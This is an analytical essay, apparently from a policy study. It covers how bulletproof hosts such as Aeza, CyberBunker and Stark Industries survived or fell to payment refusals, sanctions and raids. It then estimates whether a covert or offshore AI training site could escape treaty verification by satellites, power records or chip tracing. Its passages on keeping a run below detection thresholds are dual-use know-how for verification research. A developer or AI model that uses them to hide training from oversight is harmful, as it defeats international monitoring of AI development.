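Nobody has to approve a Bitcoin payment. The sender broadcasts it to a network of computers, which add it to a public record, and no bank stands between the two parties to refuse it. But the record is permanent, and anyone can read it. An investigator who learns that an address belongs to a host can list every payment it has received and see where the money went next. (Some currencies hide this information. MaxiDed accepted two that can, Monero and Zcash.)

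In July 2025 the US Treasury included a cryptocurrency address in its sanctions on Aeza, a Russian bulletproof host. The tracing company Chainalysis found that the address had received over $350,000, according to The Block's *OFAC sanctions Tron-based crypto address linked to Russian bulletproof hosting service provider* (2025). TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* gives the same figure and adds that money regularly went from the address to payment companies and to international exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

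A refusal by these exchanges could still have had an effect. Aeza could receive cryptocurrency from anyone, but it would usually have had to convert the funds before paying for anything priced in roubles or dollars, and an exchange can freeze an account or report its owner. The day after the announcement, Nominis (2025), another tracing company, reported that the listed address was still in use. One day is too short to judge the effect on the exchanges, but Aeza could also create a new address for free. Investigators would then have to link that address to Aeza before an exchange could know to refuse it.

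### When there is a payment to refuse

The campaign against pirated software worked because the shops had to sell to strangers. Anyone could make a test purchase to identify a shop's bank, and do it again when the shop opened a new account. The shops also needed steady small payments from people who expected to use a credit card. A host with a few dozen regular customers is a harder target because it can turn away newcomers and ask its regulars to pay in whatever form it likes.

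Payments are harder to cut off when a bank is willing to handle them. In 2012 the State Bank of Mauritius was still handling payments for many of the medicine programmes, and it labelled them correctly, so Visa could see what they were. Visa could have threatened to expel the bank, but it had no such power over a service like WebMoney, which ran its own payment system. Pressure on such a service has to come from the state where it is based or from the banks it uses to exchange money with the rest of the world.

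Operators who fund themselves have no customer payments to block. DepFile, the file-sharing site run by MaxiDed's owners, never paid for its servers, so it had no rent payments for MaxiDed's payment companies to refuse, although it still had to collect subscriptions from its own users. A developer with enough money for a whole training run would not need subscriptions until the model was finished, so until then a bank could stop only its payments to suppliers.

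## Sanctions, raids and arrests, and the role of the host state

When a bank or a network refuses a host's business, the host keeps its servers and can look for another supplier. Police can seize the servers and arrest the people who run them, but only where the host state allows it. German and Dutch police have raided bulletproof hosts on their own territory. Western governments cannot do that in Russia, so they have sanctioned Russian hosts instead.

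### A bunker in Germany

From 2013, CyberBunker rented out servers in a decommissioned NATO bunker in Germany. Its operators advertised that they would host everything except child pornography and anything to do with terrorism, and would keep servers online "no matter what". *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) reports that 600 armed police seized the site in September 2019. The operators could not defend the bunker against the state where it was located.

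German prosecutors charged eight people with involvement in running CyberBunker. They alleged that one customer, a drug market called Flugsvamp, handled about 90 percent of Sweden's online drug trade. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted all eight of involvement in a criminal organisation and sentenced their leader to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of aiding their customers' individual crimes because it was not satisfied that they had known about particular ones. American investigators had struggled to show that McColo was complicit in what its customers did, but the German court could imprison CyberBunker's operators for the way they ran the business, without linking them to each crime.

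Kopp and colleagues examined whether outsiders could have recognised CyberBunker from its network alone. They identified three address blocks, containing 2,304 addresses in total, and checked routing records from June 2013 until the raid. The upstream providers never changed, so systems like ASwatch, which look for frequent changes, would probably have missed CyberBunker. Spamhaus had listed it as a host of known spammers, but apparently no provider dropped it over complaints in those six years.

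The researchers also examined traffic recorded over six weeks in the summer of 2019 at a large Internet provider and an exchange where networks connect, which came to 18.9 terabytes. The paper gives an average rate of 4.5 megabits per second, but that total works out to about 42 megabits per second. Even the higher figure is modest for a whole data center, though the two observation points would have missed some traffic. Someone inside the data center was scanning the equivalent of 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses for a weakness in routers. Many of the outgoing web packets were unusually small, which fits the short messages that command-and-control servers send.

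The websites looked less alarming than the indictment suggested. Of 468 sites with an archived front page, 152 were blogs full of automatically generated text, 112 were unused domains, and only 33 sold drugs. But this survey covered ordinary domain names, so it would have missed darknet markets like Flugsvamp, which people reach through anonymity software.

### Disconnection by court order

A court order can disconnect a host without a police raid, as a US case showed in 2009. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Pricewert, which traded as 3FN. The FTC alleged that 3FN recruited criminals as customers, helped them run botnets, and either ignored takedown requests or moved the offending customer to another address. According to the FTC, the court froze 3FN's assets and ordered its upstream providers and data centers to stop serving it, and they disconnected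 its servers.

Some of the evidence against 3FN came from McColo. Associated Press' *FTC shuts allegedly rogue Internet provider* (2009) reports that NASA investigators traced break-ins on the agency's computers to McColo's servers. A search under warrant then revealed that instant messages between 3FN's employees and customers had passed through those servers. Cutting off McColo evidently did not destroy this evidence, though some network operators had feared it would ruin investigations.

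Unlike McColo, 3FN could not easily buy a new connection through a reseller, because the order covered its suppliers together and the freeze left it without money to pay another. The FTC also had an easier case than a criminal prosecutor would have had, since it only had to persuade a judge that 3FN had engaged in an unfair business practice. In May 2010 the FTC announced that the court had made the ban permanent, told a receiver to sell the servers, and ordered the company to hand over $1.08 million (FTC 2010). That probably put 3FN out of business, although spam volumes had recovered long before then.

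### What a sanctions listing does

A court in California cannot give orders to a data center in St. Petersburg. In 2025 the United States and its allies sanctioned three Russian hosts: Zservers in February, Aeza in July and Media Land in November. U.S. sanctions freeze any property a host has in the United States or that Americans hold for it, and bar Americans from doing business with it. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* adds that civil liability is strict, so the government can fine a supplier that did not know the company was sanctioned. Britain and Australia also freeze assets. In Australia, anyone who provides assets to a sanctioned host risks up to ten years in prison, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

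A Russian host may own very little in these countries, so a freeze alone might not hurt it much. The bigger threat is to its suppliers, because a network that carries its traffic, a company that leases it IP addresses, or an exchange that converts its cryptocurrency now risks a fine. In *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA*, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, also warns of secondary sanctions in its entries for Aeza's managers. These are penalties on foreigners who deal with a listed person, even if the deal has no connection to the United States.

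American sanctions also automatically cover any company in which listed people together own at least 50 percent. Three listed men each owned 33 percent of Aeza. If only one of them took a 33 percent stake in a new company, the rule would not block it, but it would if two of them did, because together they would own 66 percent. The rule does not cover a company whose owner on paper is unlisted, so officials have to discover the company's connection to listed people and list it separately.

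### Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers on 11 February 2025 for renting servers to users of LockBit, a program that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, named the company and two individuals. Britain's foreign ministry also named XHOST, a British front company, and six employees (FCDO, 2025). Zservers was Russian, but it had machines in Russia, the United States, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Finland, according to OFAC data that ForkLog cites. Police in the other four countries could seize the servers there without Russia's help. The governments' announcements describe what Zservers had done, but they came too early to show how much the sanctions hurt it.

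Aeza's response is better documented. The Treasury listed it on 1 July 2025. On 10 July a new autonomous system appeared, registered to Hypercore, a British company. The security firm Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's addresses start moving to Hypercore's network on 20 July, by which time Hypercore had more than 2,100 addresses. Because the addresses themselves stayed the same, blocking them individually would still have stopped the traffic after the move, but blocking only Aeza's network number would have let it back in.

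Silent Push was unsure whether Hypercore was Aeza under a new name or a closely allied business. American officials decided it was a front for Aeza and sanctioned it on 19 November, about four months after Silent Push had seen the move. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that they also sanctioned Aeza's new director and two more front companies, in Serbia and Uzbekistan. Registering a company takes much less work than proving who controls it, so Aeza could set up another front more easily than officials could respond.

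Britain was even slower than the United States, listing Aeza Group four and a half months later. During that time, Aeza's main replacement network belonged to a company registered in Britain. The Record says that Britain also sanctioned Hypercore the same day it listed Aeza, but the UK government notice names only Aeza Group, Media Land and a related company as newly listed entities.

Media Land, the third host, joined the American, British and Australian sanctions lists on the same day. Britain's National Crime Agency says that Media Land's director, Alexander Volosovik, had enabled online crime for almost a decade under the name Yalishanda. In the agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, the head of its cybercrime unit predicted on the day of the listing that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to launch and profit from attacks, but no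 measurement supports this. Media Land may be less exposed to sanctions than Zservers. One of its sister companies is called Data Center Kirishi, after a Russian town, and if Media Land keeps its machines there, it has fewer foreign suppliers who might drop it.

### How Stark Industries changed its name

The European Union had tried the same approach against Stark Industries, a host that its founders registered in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The founders were two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, who also ran its parent company, PQ Hosting. According to the EU, Russian state-sponsored groups used Stark's servers for cyberattacks and disinformation. The EU listed Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025), a report by a security company, used public address records to reconstruct what Stark did around that date:

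| Date in 2025 | Days from the listing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 37 before | Most of Stark's Russian address blocks pass to UFO Hosting, a new company in Moscow |
| 8 May | 12 before | Radio Free Europe reports on a leaked EU document that names the brothers |
| 16 May | 4 before | Stark's network turns up under a new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus |
| 29 May | 9 after | PQ Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting, and address blocks start passing to WorkTitans, a Dutch company |
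| 24 June | 35 after | WorkTitans has an autonomous system of its own |

Recorded Future concludes that the listing was "largely ineffective". This is partly because the leak gave the brothers 12 days to prepare, but the transfers to Moscow began more than three weeks before the leak. The brothers either had an earlier warning or moved those blocks for some other reason.

The EU mentioned PQ Hosting in the list but did not sanction it. It also left out MIRhosting, a Dutch company that KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) identifies as Stark's second main link to the Internet. Brian Krebs, who runs that site, had named MIRhosting a year before the listing.

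Recorded Future puts some of the responsibility on RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates Internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. Stark could change its name easily because it controlled large blocks of addresses and could ask the registry to record them under another company. The registry's own records for PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans all listed the same email address, which Recorded Future traced to a Russian network operator. In Recorded Future's view, sanctions against such hosts will keep failing until RIPE NCC intervenes.

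RIPE NCC is based in Amsterdam and has to obey EU sanctions, but the list named only Stark and the brothers. To refuse the later transfers, its staff would have had to decide that companies outside the list belonged to people on it. If they were wrong, an innocent company could have lost its network. A registry also does not carry traffic, so a host whose addresses it withdrew could keep announcing them for as long as other networks accepted the announcements. RIPE NCC could have delayed Stark, perhaps by weeks, but it could not have shut it down alone.

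### The Dutch arrests of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the EU's listing, Dutch financial investigators seized more than 800 servers from two data centers and arrested the men who ran WorkTitans and MIRhosting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the charge was breaking sanctions law by making economic resources available to listed people. The sanctions had made it a crime to supply Stark from the Netherlands, though they had not stopped Stark. Without the sanctions, prosecutors would probably have had to prove that the two companies were complicit in their customers' attacks.

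The main factual dispute is over who controlled WorkTitans. The investigators believe it was a front for the sanctioned host, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Andrey Nesterenko, who founded MIRhosting, told Krebs that the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions and that nobody intended to evade them. The address records only partly support his account, because blocks kept moving to WorkTitans for weeks after the listing. Even if the machines moved earlier, a court would have to decide whether the brothers continued to benefit from them.

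MIRhosting also denies that the attacks came from its network. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its traffic for October and November 2025 and found 4,468 suspicious surges, all aimed at addresses on its network. Nobody has independently checked this review. As of June 2026, the investigation was still open and no court had convicted MIRhosting or its founder.

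After the raid, THE.Hosting told some customers that the data on their servers was lost and could not be recovered, but its network stayed online. The security company ELLIO runs decoy machines that record attempted break-ins. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* reports that about 20 addresses on THE.Hosting's network probed the decoys on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after, which was a normal rate. Eight days after the raid, the network still announced 484 blocks, or at least 124,000 addresses. About a third of the ranges that ELLIO had recently seen in use had disappeared from the Internet, and none had reappeared under another network.

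These figures show that the network survived, but they are weak evidence of how many customers it lost. Twenty or thirty addresses are a tiny sample of 124,000, and a few customers who scan constantly could account for all of them. It is also unclear how the network stayed connected. Krebs found in 2025 that WorkTitans connected entirely through MIRhosting, and MIRhosting said after the raid that it had paused services to WorkTitans. Either WorkTitans had found another upstream provider by then, or the pause did not cover everything. WorkTitans' servers may also have been spread across several countries, so the Dutch police could have seized everything within their reach and still left most of the business running.

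The earlier effect of the sanctions is equally hard to measure. In September 2025, a reader who runs servers commented under Krebs's article that malicious traffic from Stark had fallen sharply without a matching rise at its successors, and guessed that customers had been scared off. ELLIO saw Stark's old network go quiet by the end of October, but THE.Hosting's new network, which first probed ELLIO's decoys in August, peaked at over two million scanning sessions a month in November and December. If some customers did leave, ELLIO's figures suggest that others soon replaced them.

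### Why host states tolerate bulletproof hosts

Russia does not explain why it leaves such hosts alone, so its reasons are partly guesswork. The most obvious reason, as with the Russian Business Network, is that most of the victims are abroad. Russia's constitution also forbids extraditing its citizens. Some hosts may also be useful to the government. Aeza's servers supported Doppelganger, a campaign that spread Kremlin propaganda through copies of newspaper websites, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian bulletproof hosting for supporting cybercrime*. NoName057(16), a group that attacks European government websites, used Stark's servers. The US Justice Department says the group's members include employees of a Kremlin-backed organisation.

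Russian police do act against hosts whose customers do harm in Russia. In April 2025 they arrested Aeza's chief executive, Arsenii Penzev, in Moscow, and also detained co-owner Yurii Bozoyan and two employees. Penzev was charged with leading a criminal organisation and enabling large-scale drug trafficking because Aeza had hosted BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market. His arrest suggests that Russian prosecutors can treat hosting as a crime when they want to.

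The Russian authorities do not seem to have wanted to close Aeza. According to the Treasury, a third owner, Igor Knyazev, ran the company in the absence of Penzev and Bozoyan, and the Treasury still considered it worth sanctioning three months after the arrests. The ransomware groups among its customers apparently kept their servers. A host in Russia can therefore keep operating after its managers are arrested over one customer, as long as its other customers attack foreigners.

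Western states have also tolerated bulletproof hosts, though more because they act slowly than by choice. CyberBunker operated in Germany for six years, and Stark, XHOST and Hypercore were all nominally British companies. Cian Heasley, a consultant at the security company Acumen Cyber, told Bloomberg that Russian hackers depend on Western hardware more than they like to admit, but get away with it because police take so long to shut a host down. The Next Web adds that operators have often set up again elsewhere by the time investigators have a warrant. Police do eventually act, and they can arrest an owner away from the data center. In October 2024 Spanish police arrested a man suspected of owning a bulletproof host, The Record reports. An owner who stays in Russia can avoid that kind of arrest, but must also avoid customers like BlackSprut.

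## What a large training run needs and what can be seen from outside

German police could raid CyberBunker because they knew where it was. Inspectors or intelligence agencies would first have to find a secret training site. Their chances of finding it depend mostly on how much equipment it holds, and the size of the training run determines the minimum amount.

### Chips and power

The number of chips a run needs is

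chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds).

Take the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and a run of 90 days, or about 7.78 million seconds. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give a combined peak speed for 2,048 H100s that works out at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this calculation assumes that they achieve 40 percent of the peak. In 90 days one H100 then performs

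10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 of them.

Estimates of the power needed per chip range from about 1 to 1.5 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW for each H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses about 1.2 kW. Teague and colleagues use about 1.5 kW, which includes the rest of the servers and the network. Cooling and other overheads on land might add 20 to 40 percent, for a total of roughly 1.2 to 2.1 kW. The table uses 1.5 kW throughout.

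| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Power | Cost to build | Floor area, in Sealand decks | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.5 MW | $14 million | 0.1 | 37 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.8 MW | $140 million | 1.2 | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 48 MW | $1.4 billion | 12 | 2.6 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 161,000 | 240 MW | $7 billion | 58 | 13 days |

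The costs are based on a typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks large data centers. Small sites may cost more per megawatt. The floor areas are scaled from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres. Sealand's deck covers about 557 square metres. Colossus 2, in Memphis, had the most computing capacity of any site in Epoch AI's database in November 2026, equal to about 1.1 million H100s. The last column assumes that one run could use all of that capacity at the same 40 percent.

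Sealand could physically have held the smallest of these runs, the size at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would start to ban training. About 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so four containers would be enough and would cover about a fifth of the deck. Powering them would be harder. The run would draw about half a megawatt for 90 days, using about 1,040 megawatt-hours, and a diesel generator that gets four kilowatt-hours from a litre would burn nearly 3,000 litres a day. The 10²⁶ run would need a dozen decks of that size and a small power station.

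How easily a developer could hide a run therefore depends most on where an agreement sets its threshold. From the first row of the table to the last, the site grows from a few containers to an industrial complex that draws as much power as a small city.

Newer chips lower the requirements in every row of the table. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At that precision an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, twice the speed assumed in the table, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses it. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 MW, or 0.81 kW each before cooling. With such chips, 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 16,000 H100-equivalents and 18 MW including overheads, compared with 48 MW in the table. This estimate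 keeps the assumption that chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, which may be optimistic at 8-bit precision.

The power needed for a given amount of computing is likely to keep falling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that one Nebraska site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW to 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power per unit of computing by almost two-thirds. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain of about 1.6 times a year in performance per watt. If training methods also keep improving threefold a year, the power needed to reach a given level of capability would fall by a factor of almost five each year.

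### What satellites show

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff recognise an AI data center from above by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. This combination distinguishes a data center from a warehouse or a factory.

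Construction is easier to see than operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a planned 100 MW site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image showed disturbed ground there the day before the developer, Khazna, announced the project in October 2024. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still seemed incomplete in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from plan to operation, so analysts have a long time to notice one.

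After that there is much less to see, and a few parked cars show only that staff are present. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. An analyst who does not already know where to look may be unable to tell even a very large one from other buildings, and a small one can sit inside an ordinary building.

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how a site's visible equipment changes with its size. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A container with 100 H100s needs only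 air-conditioning units of a type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW if nobody has disguised them. This figure rests on one test, in which a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. A program that recognises every large data center may also flag many ordinary buildings, which somebody would have to check.

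On the table's assumptions, the runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP need less than 10 MW and the run of 10²⁶ needs much more. But a developer who can wait needs fewer chips and so less power. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year instead of 90 days needs about 12 MW with H100s and under 5 MW with chips like those at Abilene. A patient developer might therefore be able to break a ban set at 10²⁶ FLOP without building anything that satellites would pick out.

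This is a reason to limit the speed of a site as well as the total size of a run. Koopmanschap and Barten list two such proposals, one banning speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other above 10²⁰. These limits correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so satellites would have a fair chance of finding an undisguised violation. Scher and colleagues would monitor anything above 16 H100s, but a group of chips that small is far too small for satellites to find.

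### From cooling units to megawatts

Satellite images do not show the chips, so Epoch AI often has to estimate a site's power from its cooling. Its analysts count the cooling units and note the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of each unit. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products turns these measurements into a capacity for each unit. Two further steps give the power:

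power of the computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

power of the whole site = power of the computing equipment × peak overhead.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI normally uses a peak overhead of 1.2 for the sites of large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for other sites.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 211.7 MW, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

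Most estimates are less accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. Epoch AI also used these reference figures to tune the model, so the comparison is not fully independent. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If it estimates a site at 100 MW, the true figure should be between about 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five.

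Analysts can also misidentify cooling equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. Some buildings show no obvious cooling. Amazon's standard data center design has no fans visible from above but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as equipment packs more power into the same space.

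Errors of this size matter little to an inspector who only wants to know whether a site exists, but they matter more at a site its owner has declared. If a company declares 100 MW and has 140 MW, the extra 40 MW is nearly enough for the 10²⁶ run in the table, and an inspector counting the cooling units might miss it.

### Heat on land and under the sea

Ordinary images show how much cooling a site has but not how fast the fans are turning, so they do not show whether the site is busy or idle. Thermal images can help, and Epoch AI sometimes uses ones taken from drones to check whether a site is operating. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite, HotSat-2, that can resolve heat sources about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects images that sharp to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. A host state can refuse drones access to its airspace, but satellites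 do not need that access. Heat alone does not show whether a building contains AI chips or a factory.

Heat is harder to detect in water than in air. Underwater data centers exist, but only at small scale. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kW, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100s underwater. They found that seawater could cool the chips and an ordinary submarine power cable could supply them. They think thermal cameras would probably miss the heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but identifying the source of the noise would be hard.

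Keeping the site running would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted every half hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for instance by reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fibre, and they cannot do that inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The operator would need a large stock of spare chips and connections already in place, and the run would still take longer.

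Building an underwater data center would attract attention. Teague and colleagues estimate that 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, a task that requires the same skill in making pressure hulls, and that perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cable. Most of these ships broadcast their positions. They conclude that a state hiding a data center would more likely put it underground or disguise it as another industry on land. Technicians could reach the machines on a platform like Sealand, but anyone passing in a boat could see it.

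### Records and people

Electricity records can reveal a data center because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally steady demand, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. A site that draws 0.1 MW is hard to pick out from millions of ordinary business customers. Between these sizes, a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the demand of 5,500 American homes. They also note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a capable state could power a hidden site without using the public grid.

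Permits are often more informative than images. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. Permits can also expose violations. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 there in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. This worked because local authorities required permits and published them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that rules on publication vary even within the United States. A host state that wanted to attract AI developers could keep the files secret.

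Investigators can also use sales records to trace the chips instead of looking for the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If all of those were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, six times as much as the largest run in the table. No single owner is likely to have them all, but there are enough missing chips to conceal any of these runs. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialised parts besides chips, and that the suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site.

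Finally, a large site needs technicians, builders and researchers, and any of them might talk, as Lackey did after he left HavenCo. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work. They rate gathering intelligence from human sources as highly feasible and say it would take less than a year to prepare. But a small site employs fewer people who could reveal it, and a host state can threaten them.

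Koopmanschap and Barten point out that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. Suppose that satellites, electricity records and informants would each reveal a site 30 percent of the time. If the methods were independent, all three would miss it about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and at least one would reveal it about 66 percent of the time. In practice they may not be independent, because a government that protects a site can withhold electricity records, keep permits secret, refuse inspectors and intimidate staff all at once. Satellites and foreign sales records would still work, which makes them more valuable against a hostile host state than against a dishonest company in a cooperative one.

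### Whether a covert site would stay hidden

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) states that the massive chillers large data centers need are hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart think covert data centers may be difficult to detect and would rather track the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories.

Part of this disagreement comes from the size of the sites each considers. Epoch AI wrote about some of the largest data centers in the world. Scher and Thiergart worry mainly about a state that divides a run among clusters of about 5,000 chips, and they accept that a single site with 100,000 H100s would probably be detectable. They also assume a well-resourced government that is trying to conceal its sites, whereas Epoch AI mostly studies companies that aren't trying to hide theirs.

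Epoch AI's success is limited evidence that covert sites can be found, because its searches often begin with a company announcement or a news report. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI staff searched the county, found newly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. They already knew which county to search and what design to look for. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss obscure sites below 100 MW, and every run in the table except the largest needs less power than that.

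Epoch AI's database covered about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a range of 30 to 78 percent, up from about 15 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and began with American ones, so the other 55 percent did not necessarily escape detection. An intelligence agency would have better sensors, as well as intercepted messages and spies. The coverage figure still shows how much work it takes to compile a list, even when most owners are not hiding their sites.

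Scher and Thiergart have no example of a large AI site that stayed secret either. They infer from the clusters' small size and a state's resources that hiding one is feasible. Their argument is strong for a cluster of 5,000 chips, since a 6 MW site has few distinctive features, but weaker for one of 50,000.

In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten take a position between the two. They think inspectors could find most undisguised sites with at least about 10,000 H100s. They cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they expect those near the upper end to be difficult to hide. They attach no probabilities and say that active concealment needs more study. On the table's assumptions, sites in that range could complete runs of roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI is probably right about single sites above that range, and Scher and Thiergart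 about those below it.

Governments would have to decide how much of this uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the choice to the nuclear test-ban talks, which led to a 1963 treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required intrusive verification. An AI agreement could similarly set its threshold high enough for satellites to check, but it would then permit every smaller run.

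Some offshore developers might not try to hide. HavenCo and CyberBunker advertised because each thought its location would protect it. A developer in a host state that had openly rejected an agreement could do the same, and other governments would then know where its chips were but could not send in the police.

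## Whether the same pressure would stop an offshore AI data center

Suppose a developer openly builds an AI data center in a state that has rejected a limit on training. The site costs about $1.4 billion and draws 48 MW, and its 32,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Other governments know where it is, but the host state will not let their police in. They could still try the measures that companies and governments have used against bulletproof hosts. The timing would differ, because a web host needs its suppliers every day, while a training site needs most of its suppliers only until the run begins.

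| Measure | A bulletproof web host | The AI site before it opens | The AI site during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Goes offline until another network takes it | Little effect | Little effect on training |
| Blocked payments | Loses its customers' money | May lose lenders, insurers and sellers | Little effect if the developer has paid in advance |
| Refusal by suppliers | Rents servers elsewhere | Waits months or years for chips and power equipment | Keeps going on its spares |
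| Loss of the servers | Customers restart elsewhere | Loses what it has installed | Loses most of the $1.4 billion |

### Disconnection

McColo's customers lost their business when nobody could reach its servers. Training an AI model at a single site needs little outside traffic, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside the building. The training data still has to come in, staff who work elsewhere have to send instructions, and the finished model has to go out.

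A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it over an ordinary business connection of 1 gigabit per second takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The transfer would take about four years over HavenCo's 128-kilobit-per-second satellite link. The training data is larger. Ten trillion tokens of text at about four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, which would take 3.7 days to send at 1 gigabit per second. But a courier can carry all of this onto a plane on a few large disks. Images and video would need more disks. A developer that trains its model to use live websites would need a working connection, though stored copies of the pages could replace some of that traffic.

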